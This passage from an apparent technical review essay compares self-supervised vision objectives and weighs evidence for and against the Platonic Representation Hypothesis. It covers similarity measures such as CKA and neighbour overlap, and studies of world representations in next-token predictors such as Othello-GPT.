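Developers have adopted mixed objectives. *DIME* (2026) describes how DINOv2 added masked patch prediction to DINO's objective of matching views of the same image, and how DINOv3 added another term because patch-level features deteriorated during long training. *Growing to See* (2026) measured attention in a large DINOv3 network with Park's statistics. Attention was most local, and depended most on the attending patch, around layers 8 to 11. In versions that grew during training, this pattern appeared in the first few layers. Where a network shifts from local to global attention depends on the training schedule as well as the objective.

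### A matched comparison of four objectives

Englert and Dubbelman trained the same vision transformer on frames from the same videos for 80,000 updates under each objective. They then froze the network and trained small output modules for several tasks. "Camera rotation" is the share of cases in which such a module correctly estimated how the camera had turned between frames.

| Objective | Naming objects (%) | Labelling regions (%) | Indoor depth error (lower is better) | Camera rotation (%) |
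|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching views and filling in patches (DINOv2) | 62.2 | 25.0 | 0.97 | 45.2 |
| Latent prediction (I-JEPA) | 48.3 | 14.3 | 1.11 | 39.0 |
| Masked pixels (MAE) | 42.7 | 10.2 | 1.20 | 86.2 |
| Denoising | 25.0 | 3.7 | 1.26 | 84.7 |

The two objectives that predict pixels did worst on objects and depth but far better than the others on camera rotation. A likely reason DINOv2 and I-JEPA scored low on rotation is that neither has to reproduce exact pixels, which shift whenever the camera moves. Learning to match different crops may also teach DINOv2 to discard the viewpoint, but that would not explain why I-JEPA, which predicts parts of a single picture, scored even lower.

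DINOv2 was the best at estimating depth, which is a geometric task, so the pattern is not a simple trade-off between meaning and geometry. Estimating depth from a single picture depends partly on recognising objects and surfaces, while estimating rotation depends on small displacements between two pictures.

The short training schedule probably hurt MAE and denoising most. In earlier work, MAE was still improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet. Longer training could therefore change the ranking on object recognition. The rotation result is harder to explain this way, because the networks that seem to need more training are already ahead on it. The four objectives also received the same number of updates but different amounts of computation.

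Adding MAE's loss to DINOv2 raised object accuracy from 62.2% to 62.8% and improved all three tests of region labelling by 0.4 to 0.7 points. This agrees with Park's finding that the objectives complement each other. The gains are small, though, perhaps because DINOv2 already fills in patches. Adding denoising lowered object accuracy to 60.4%.

### What a diffusion model represents as it removes noise

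A diffusion model learns to denoise pictures at many noise levels, and different information helps at each level. Under squared error, the best estimate of a clean picture is the average of all the pictures that fit the noisy one. When the noise is heavy, many pictures fit, and their average shows little more than a blurred layout. As the noise falls, fewer pictures fit, and details such as fur or lettering start to affect the loss.

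Experiments broadly follow this order. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) reviews earlier work. Linear probes could read depth and the outline of the main object in early denoising steps. Other researchers found semantic directions, where shifting the activations along a direction changes one property of the picture, and the same directions worked across steps. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to study when and where a model settles parts of a picture. In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used them to show that one block mainly affected composition, another local details, and a third colour, lighting and style.

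Probes and dictionaries give numbers or directions that a person still has to interpret. Yamamoto and colleagues instead trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions about the activations of a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses the activations into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder tokens in the language model. Training used about 2.5 million question–answer pairs from 500,000 activation samples. They trained a separate version for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 denoising steps.

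The test covered 1,000 new pictures. Some questions concerned details in the prompt, such as what a person was repairing, and others concerned details the diffusion model had added, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt gave none. At all three steps, the reader did better than a somewhat larger vision-language model that received the picture decoded at the same step. The reader did poorly without the activations or with activations from the wrong picture, so it was not simply guessing likely answers.

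Accuracy on prompt details changed little between steps, as expected, since the prompt is available throughout, but accuracy on other details rose. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while textures, clothing, hair and exact object identities became much more readable later. Accuracy improved mainly between steps 6 and 13 for colour and material, and between steps 13 and 21 for the number of objects. A low score at step 6 could also mean that the information was present but the reader could not extract it.

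At step 6, the reader could sometimes name details that were still blurred in the decoded picture, so the activations hold more information than the model's current best estimate shows. If the sampling procedure adds no fresh noise, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the final picture, so some information about every detail exists from the beginning. The reader's success shows that part of this information is already accessible by step 6.

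Yamamoto and colleagues also checked that the information the reader uses affects the diffusion model's output. They scored 1,375 components of the model by their effect on the reader's answers. For pairs of pictures that differed in one property, such as whether they were in oil paint or watercolour, they swapped the outputs of the highest-scoring components. Swapping 4 components changed the property in 56% of cases and swapping 32 changed it in 86%, compared with 7.5% and 12.5% for random components. The feed-forward layer in the first block mattered for every property, while most of the other important components varied by property. The results come from one diffusion model and one training run per reader, and a language model judged the answers.

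### Borrowing features from another objective

Denoising seems to benefit from the kind of features that DINOv2 learns. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, introduced a method called REPA that adds a second term to the loss of a diffusion transformer:

L = L_denoise − λ · average over patches of sim(DINOv2(clean patch), g(h))

Here h is the diffusion model's vector for the same patch in the noisy picture, g is a small trainable network, sim is a similarity score and λ sets the weight of the term. With this term added, the diffusion model took fewer than 400,000 training steps to match the image quality that the ordinary version reached after 7 million.

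The result suggests that recognising what a picture contains helps a model denoise it, and that the denoising loss alone teaches this slowly. It does not show that an ordinary diffusion model would eventually learn DINOv2's features, since the extra term supplies them. DINOv2's features sped up denoising, but denoising seems to help DINOv2 much less. Englert and Dubbelman found that a denoising loss mostly harmed it, at least in short training.

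### One dictionary for several models

To find out which features models share, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a single dictionary to three vision models. These were DINOv2, SigLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. At each training step, the method picks one model i at random, encodes its activations into a sparse code Z, and uses that code to reconstruct the activations of all three:

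L = Σ (j = 1 to 3) ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z⁽ⁱ⁾ D⁽ʲ⁾‖

A⁽ʲ⁾ holds the activations of model j, and D⁽ʲ⁾ is that model's version of the dictionary. Entry 500, for example, has a different direction in each model but should stand for the same concept. The dictionary has 6,144 entries and covers only the last layer.

The shared entries included ones for colours, curves, thin wiry objects, dog faces and groups of animal faces. Thasarathan and colleagues used the entropy of each entry's activity across the models to measure how widely it was shared. They scaled this measure so that an entry active equally often in all three models scores 1. More than 1,000 entries scored near 1. Another group clustered around 0.6, close to the score of 0.63 (log 2 / log 3) for an entry equally active in two models and inactive in the third. Very few entries were specific to one model.

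The most widely shared concepts also appeared to be the most important. Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each entry was active in all three models on the same patch, and compared this count with the entry's "energy", the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction. The correlation was 0.63 over all entries and 0.89 over those active together at least 1,000 times.

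The measures themselves create part of this link. If a concept became twice as common in the pictures and nothing else about it changed, its count of joint activity would double. Its average contribution would also double, so its energy would quadruple. Common concepts will therefore look both shared and important. The training loss also favours entries that help reconstruct all three models. Only 23% to 38% of the entries, depending on the model, had a close match in a dictionary trained on that model alone.

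Entries active almost only in DINOv2 mostly responded to spatial structure. Some responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, and others to uphill slopes, tilted views, the corners of boxes or the rims of domes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these features to DINOv2's matching of different crops and its masked prediction. That explanation is consistent with DINOv2's good depth scores in the matched comparison. SigLIP had its own entries that linked pictures to writing, such as one that responded to both star shapes and the word "star". The caption-matching objective explains these well. The DINOv2 features are harder to attribute to its objectives because the three models also learned from different images.

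### Dimensions shared with primate vision

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they computed how similarly it represented every pair of pictures, then broke this table of similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension might have high values for pictures of food and low values for everything else. They matched dimensions one to one between models and scored each by how consistently it reappeared. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while agreement between repeated analyses of the same model was typically 0.84.

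Raters could make sense of the most widely shared dimensions far more often than the least shared. They found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Most of the widely shared dimensions (80%) grouped pictures by meaning, whether or not the pictures also looked alike.

Yet widely shared dimensions were no more important to a model than others. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension and measured how much worse they could then reconstruct the similarities. The decline was almost unrelated to how widely models shared the dimension, with a typical correlation of 0.08 within a model. This conflicts with the strong link between energy and universality in the universal dictionary. The methods differ in many ways, but removal tests importance more directly than energy does, so the claim that important concepts are universal needs better evidence.

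Mahner and colleagues also conclude that no single design choice, including the objective, accounts for universality. Their evidence on objectives is mixed. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and data, the type of task explained about 60% of the variation in universality. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and a denoising network that was not a diffusion model scored lowest. Contrastive networks scored well above other self-supervised ones, but the comparison covered only ten networks and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Another comparison, between caption matching and view matching, covered nine networks. These samples are too small to rule out large effects, and the researchers name no masked or diffusion model in either comparison.

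The link with biological vision is stronger. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74). They were also better at predicting which of three pictures people would call the odd one out (r = 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the other half predicted 37%, while guessing would get 33%.

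One explanation is that brains and models both adapt to the same visual world. Another is that people favoured distinctions that matter to them when they chose the pictures, training tasks and models. When other researchers trained nine of these models further on human similarity judgments, eight became more universal, which fits both explanations.

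## Do models trained on different objectives converge on one representation?

Networks with different objectives might come to resemble one another because they adapt to the same world, which may also be why vision models resemble brains. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of the world, whatever the architecture, training data, modality or objective. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as two kinds of shadow cast by the same things.

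The main evidence comes from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. A vision model processed each picture, a language model processed its caption, and the researchers checked whether the two models placed the same items close together. Language models that predicted text better matched vision models such as DINOv2 more closely, although they had learned from text alone.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

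- **Many tasks.** The more tasks a network has to solve, the fewer representations work for all of them.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
- **Simplicity.** Deep networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, and larger networks have a stronger tendency to do so.

The argument from many tasks implies that the objective still matters. Many different representations can satisfy an objective that needs little information from the input. For example, a contrastive network trained on randomly recoloured images can ignore the colour of a car. Convergence is more plausible among models with demanding objectives, such as predicting every kind of text on the web.

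The evidence only partly tests whether the objective matters. All the language models learned by predicting the next token. The vision models had several objectives, but they also differ from the language models in their training data and kind of input. Agreement between a vision model and a language model would show that different objectives are compatible with similar representations, but disagreement could come from the data or the input rather than the objective.

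### Neighbours and distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the measure behind the original result. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items closest to it in model A, and N_B(i) the k closest in model B. Then

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities between items, including how large they are. Let X and Y hold the two models' representations, with one row per item, after subtracting the average row. The linear version is

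CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one representation is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. If each representation has only one coordinate, CKA equals the squared correlation between them.

Suppose two models place six items on a line:

| | dog | wolf | car | van | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
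| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 | 11 |

In both models, the dog is nearest to the wolf, the car to the van and the apple to the pear, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. But model A places the vehicles near the animals, while model B places the fruit near the animals, and CKA is only 0.11. At k = 2, every item has one shared neighbour and one that differs, so the overlap falls to 0.5. This is barely above the average for unrelated models, k/(n − 1), which is 0.4 here.

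Huh and colleagues compared each item's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10). On the same Wikipedia items, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. This means the two models share an average of 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, which is well above the 0.1 or so expected by chance but far from complete agreement. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues found only a "very weak trend" with CKA.

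### Correcting for width and depth

Similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. The first is width. Two unrelated sets of vectors line up partly by accident, and more dimensions give them more ways to do so. Shi and colleagues give the expected CKA when items are paired at random:

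chance CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1)

P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions, which can be much lower than the networks' widths. With 1,024 items, chance CKA is 0.10 if each model has 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 if each has 400. The chance level for neighbour overlap at k = 10 is 0.01 in both cases.

Depth affects the reported similarity because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and doubling both depths gives 1,152. With more comparisons, the highest score tends to be higher by chance alone.

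Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

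corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. A score below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. After correction, a version of CKA sensitive mainly to short distances showed no alignment, so the models placed the same items close together but at different distances. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours.

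### Can the correction remove real convergence?

Shi and colleagues argue that the lost CKA trend may result from how the correction handles layers. The permutation threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. A model family can therefore lose its trend because one high-dimensional layer grows faster than the agreement does.

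For example, suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.23, so the larger model now appears less similar to the vision model. Shi and colleagues found changes of this kind in real families. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models:

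| Language-model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained after the correction. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The trend also remained with a version of CKA that has a chance level of zero. These results undermine the conclusion that the correction has ruled out global convergence, but they do not establish convergence, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons each use only three model sizes.

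The trend in neighbour overlap also depends on apparently minor choices, such as whether extreme activations are clipped before models are compared. With clipping, as in the original study, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled each vector to unit length without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. If they are not clipped, a few very large activations may dominate the comparison, but clipping also removes something the networks compute. A claim that larger models converge should hold under more than one reasonable treatment of such values.

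### Relations without exact distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objects to the contrast between local and global agreement. Neighbour overlap compares which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on the numerical similarities between them. That difference could make a pair of models score higher on one measure than the other, whether the comparison is local or global.

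To separate the two, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree joins all the items with the smallest possible total length of links. They counted the links that two models' trees shared. After the permutation correction, this score rose with model capability much as neighbour overlap did. Across the 204 pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

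They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depended on how closely the models agreed on its length:

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, each divided by a typical distance for that model, and τ sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. The average neighbour score fell to 39.2% of its original value at τ = 0.1 and 5.8% at τ = 0.01, and the tree score fell to 34.9% and 5.5%. The upward trend with capability also flattened. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between items at local and global scales, but much less on exact distances.

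The six-item example shows why the tree may capture less global structure than it appears to. The two models' trees share three of their five links, all between nearest neighbours, but disagree on both links between groups. Model A's tree links the wolf to the car and the van to the apple, while Model B's links the wolf to the apple and the pear to the car. Shi and colleagues proved that every tree must contain the nearest-neighbour links. In trained vision and language models, these made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links agreed more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that this agreement grows with model size. The tree results therefore add only limited evidence of global convergence.

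The theory of contrastive learning suggested that two objectives could put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently, which might be another reason why neighbours agree while distances do not. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 vision–language pairs. They first fitted a straight line between the two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve. In the typical pair, the curve explained only about 0.1% or less of the discrepancy beyond what the line explained. The models therefore differ in which distances are large, as well as in how large they are.

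### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Neighbour overlap at k = 10 is also a coarse measure when the dataset is small. In a set of 1,024 Wikipedia items, the ten nearest neighbours of a car might include any picture of a vehicle. If the set has millions of items, all ten can be similar cars, and the nearest neighbours in a vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model may be captions that name the same make.

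Koepke and colleagues tested this by comparing models on larger sets of items. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed roughly stable when they compared the nearest 1% of items instead. Language models that predicted text better still agreed more with DINOv2 on this coarser measure, but not on the ten nearest neighbours among a million items.

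Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the set while keeping k fixed changes the scale of the comparison, so a fall in overlap does not mean that the models have become less alike. That is correct, but some pairs of models lose much more agreement than others at the finer scale. In their own tests with 256 to 16,384 pictures, each doubling of the set reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third. The reduction was about 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for Pythia models that shared their data and objective and differed only in their random seed.

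Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures and compared how the models ranked all the distances between items. Agreement improved with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, where it was 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. CKA reached 83% to 92% of its level between vision models, because it depends mostly on a few broad directions of variation. The levels for vision models came partly from comparing DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, which has a similar objective. Vision models with less similar objectives might agree less, so some of the gap could come from the objective rather than from the difference between pictures and text.

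Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend held for newer language models, using 55 models in all. Models that outperformed those in the original study on tests of arithmetic, science, general knowledge and logic agreed less with DINOv2 than expected from the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by text prediction or by HellaSwag, the test of plausible endings. Agreement with vision models thus appears to follow skill at the pretraining task more closely than skill at reasoning.

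### Where the objective shows up in vision models

Vision models make it possible to compare training objectives while keeping the kind of input the same. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Some of the models were trained on labels, some to match images with text, and others with self-supervised methods such as matching views of the same image or restoring hidden patches.

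They mainly asked whether the similarity between two models on one collection of images predicts their similarity on another. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each collection, then correlated the scores between collections. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 on general photographs, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on flowers. The scores change, but their order stays the same and their relative gaps are similar, so the correlation is almost 1. The average correlation over all pairs of collections was 0.756.

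The training objective had the clearest effect on how consistently similarities between models carried over from one collection to another. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those between label-trained and text-matching models carried over worst. Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly. Model size had a smaller effect, with more consistent similarities between models of similar size.

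The models trained to match text were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture, but the similarities among self-supervised models were more consistent across image collections. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie representations to particular categories, which may be absent from another collection. They also note that the self-supervised objectives varied widely. That variety alone could raise the consistency score, because a correlation tends to be higher when the values compared cover a wider range.

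Differences in training data limit what we can learn about objectives from these models. Only the text-matching models were trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on the large labelled set ImageNet-21k learned from labels. The objective separated the models best in this sample, but its effect could be smaller in a sample that used the same data for every objective.

The study also tests whether better models have more similar representations. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, pairs of models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects, the link was weak, and many pairs of highly accurate models had dissimilar representations. A broad dataset seems to allow several good solutions, contrary to the expectation that demanding tasks leave only one.

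### Untrained language models are alike too

Similarity between trained models shows convergence only if training produced it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with up to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They also compared untrained, randomly initialized versions. The average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones.

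The width effect could inflate the CKA scores, since Usama and Chang did not correct for it and used only 800 inputs. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). With five neighbours, chance overlap is only 0.006, so untrained networks' representations of text are far more similar than chance would predict.

A likely reason is that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. Texts that share many words receive more similar vectors than texts that don't, whatever the weights. The permutation correction cannot remove the resulting similarity between networks, because shuffling destroys the match between inputs and so shows only how alike two unrelated representations would look. Researchers need untrained networks to measure how much agreement comes from the input and architecture alone.

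For language models compared on the same text, this result makes a high similarity score weak evidence that training causes convergence. Training made these models less alike, at least by both of these measures. The result weakens the original evidence less, because a picture and its caption share no words or pixels, so an untrained vision model and an untrained language model would have little reason to agree. An untrained baseline for the image–caption comparison would test this directly. Untrained networks also do not explain the trend with capability.

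Usama and Chang also divided the layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to represent a problem similarly and then process it differently. Their representations were also more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Sample size cannot explain the difference. Small samples raise CKA, but in a second test, on models without instruction tuning, the unsolved problems again had the higher CKA even though the group of solved problems was smaller.

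The paper does not explain why both of these figures are higher than the overall score of 0.612. Each group contained roughly a quarter of the problems, so the smaller samples may explain part of the difference. The comparison between trained and untrained models is more reliable because it used all 800 problems for both.

Shared information also had little effect on the models' answers. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time on another, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe found changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. The paper interprets this to mean that models share the information but hardly use it. Because the probe barely beat guessing, it may instead have missed the directions that affect the answers.

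### Matching individual features

Overall similarity scores cannot show whether two models have the same features. To test this, researchers can use sparse autoencoders to extract candidate features from each model, then match them across models. In the earlier comparison of Pythia with Mamba, changing the architecture reduced feature similarity only slightly, but both models predict the next token, so the comparison did not test the effect of the training objective.

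In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) examined what a match between features requires, using nine versions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. McCann trained an autoencoder on one version and applied it to another. In all but the earliest layers, the reconstructions had negative explained variance, meaning they were worse than using the average activation.

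McCann then rotated the second model's activations to match the first model's as closely as possible:

R = the rotation that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖

A₁ and A₂ are the two models' activations on the same text. After this rotation, the first model's autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance, depending on the layer.

The rotation also looked random. The squared distance between a d-dimensional rotation matrix R and the identity matrix is 2d − 2·trace(R). The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so for Pythia's 512 dimensions the expected distance is about √1024, or 32. McCann measured 31.99. The way the rotations turned different directions also matched what random rotations would produce. This fits the theory of identifiability, under which equal outputs do not determine the coordinates of a representation. Two training runs can therefore learn related features but assign them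 to unrelated directions.

Even after rotation, the two models' features match less closely than one would expect from the reconstruction scores. McCann measured whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both models. Rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and the share of features with a correlation above 0.5 from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. Reconstruction is a weak test of shared features because an autoencoder can reconstruct vectors that contain none of the model's features, provided they have the same average and covariance as real activations. In one of McCann's baselines, which used a smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, an autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise of this kind.

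Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation, feature directions from different Pythia models had an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. The best match among about 4,000 unrelated directions in this space would be a little under 0.2. McCann argues that the directions used to reconstruct activations align while those used to detect features do not. But both sets belong to the same space, so a random rotation should misalign both. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many directions barely moved. Training them from different starting weights would test this.

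McCann also took directions that steer one Pythia model and added them to others without rotating them. The directions disturbed those models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original model's. In the summary *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann predicts that rotating the directions first would help, and notes that nobody has tested the rotation account on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

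Evidence on sparse features from outside next-token prediction is less direct. Bangachev and colleagues trained autoencoders on a range of image and text models, then compared the sparse codes instead of the original vectors. The codes often agreed better across images and text than the originals did. They propose that every model combines the same attributes in its own way:

representation = D · (z ∘ m) + noise

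The list z records which attributes an item has and is the same for every model. The dictionary D gives each attribute a direction and the weights m give it a strength, and both can depend on the objective. A dog and a wolf share many attributes, so they are neighbours in any good model, but the exact distance between them depends on how much weight the model gives to being tame. This would explain why models agree more about which items are neighbours than about exact distances. This account also predicts less noise for items that are common in the training data, and language and text-embedding models did agree more about frequent words than rare ones.

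Better agreement between sparse codes does not establish that z is universal, because sparse coding also removes noise, which could itself improve agreement. The comparison measures which items have similar codes and does not match one model's features to another's. In vision, the universal dictionary fitted to DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained network did match features across objectives, but the three models also had different training data.

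For language models, the closest feature-by-feature matches are all between next-token predictors. Researchers could use the Ettin pairs to run the same test between masked and left-to-right models. They would need to compare activations at the last word of each text, because only there has the left-to-right model also read the whole text.

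## Why does next-token prediction produce world models?

A model trained only to predict the next token can also encode the state of whatever produced the tokens. The best-studied case is the board game Othello, where two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves determines the board position, but working out that position requires applying a long series of captures in order.

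Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an autoregressive model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves in which each token stood for the square where a player had placed a disc. The model received neither the rules nor any information about the board, including which squares are adjacent. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 tournament games. The random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the tournament version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

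Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the model encoded the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified at least 20%.

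*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the failure of the linear probes to their labels. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with colour labels. This encoding suits the task because it makes the rule for legal moves the same for both players.

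Both groups also tested whether the model uses this encoding by editing the encoded board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues averaged 0.10 errors by simply adding the probe's direction to the activations at each layer.

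*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of these results, in which the model first updates its encoding of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, from about move 30, the correct legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the encoded board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the model may use several circuits at once.

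### Squares that do not affect the next move

A model can predict legal moves without the whole board because many squares make no difference to them. Suppose that the current player looks at a single row:

empty, yours, mine, yours, yours, yours, yours, yours

The player can move to the empty square and trap the disc beside it. Changing the colour of either of the two discs nearest that square would make the move illegal, but changing any one of the last five would not. Those five discs may matter later, when someone plays in one of their columns. Even then, the model could work out their colours again from the full list of moves, so why does it encode them now?

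*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model learns to compute features at one position because they are useful at later positions, even if they don't help with the immediate prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the immediate prediction also happen to help later.

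Wu and colleagues used a sequence of random numbers to test pre-caching, in which a model computes values at one position and stores them for later ones. At each position, the model usually had to output the current number, but with probability p it had to output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. Computing one sine at each position and storing it is much easier than computing ten at once. The model learned to store these values even when p was 1%, where about 90% of them are never needed. When the researchers switched to "myopic" training, which stops the loss at one position from adjusting the activations at earlier positions, the error, scaled by p, rose from 0.096 to 1.10. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26.

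### Splitting the gradient into three parts

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, extended this idea to individual features. The gradient is the set of numbers that tells training how to adjust each weight to lower the loss. Pick one position and one layer, and let r be the activation vector there. The gradient then splits exactly into three parts:

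gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

- The direct part comes from the loss on the very next token and passes through r.
- The pre-cached part comes from losses on tokens further ahead. It also passes through r, because later positions read r through attention.
- The shared part comes from every path that avoids r. It can still change r, because a Transformer uses the same weights at every position.

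To separate them, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient once normally and once with r held constant. The difference is the part that passes through r, and they split this part according to which token's loss produced it. The gradient computed with r constant is the shared part.

Researchers also need to know how much each part of the training updates contributes to a particular feature. They first train a model and fit a linear probe for the feature. Then they repeat the training run with the same starting weights and data order, and measure how far each part of every update moves the probe's reading towards its final value. For example, if the final reading is 1 and the current one is 0.4, the direct part of an update has a positive influence if it moves the reading to 0.5 and a negative influence if it moves it to 0.3. The sum of a part's influences over the whole run estimates how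 much that part helped to create the feature.

### A majority vote

In the Majority task, a sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten tokens are all drawn from whichever token or tokens were most frequent in the first half. For example, the first half might be

A B A C B A A C B A

A appears five times, B three times and C twice, so the second half consists entirely of As.

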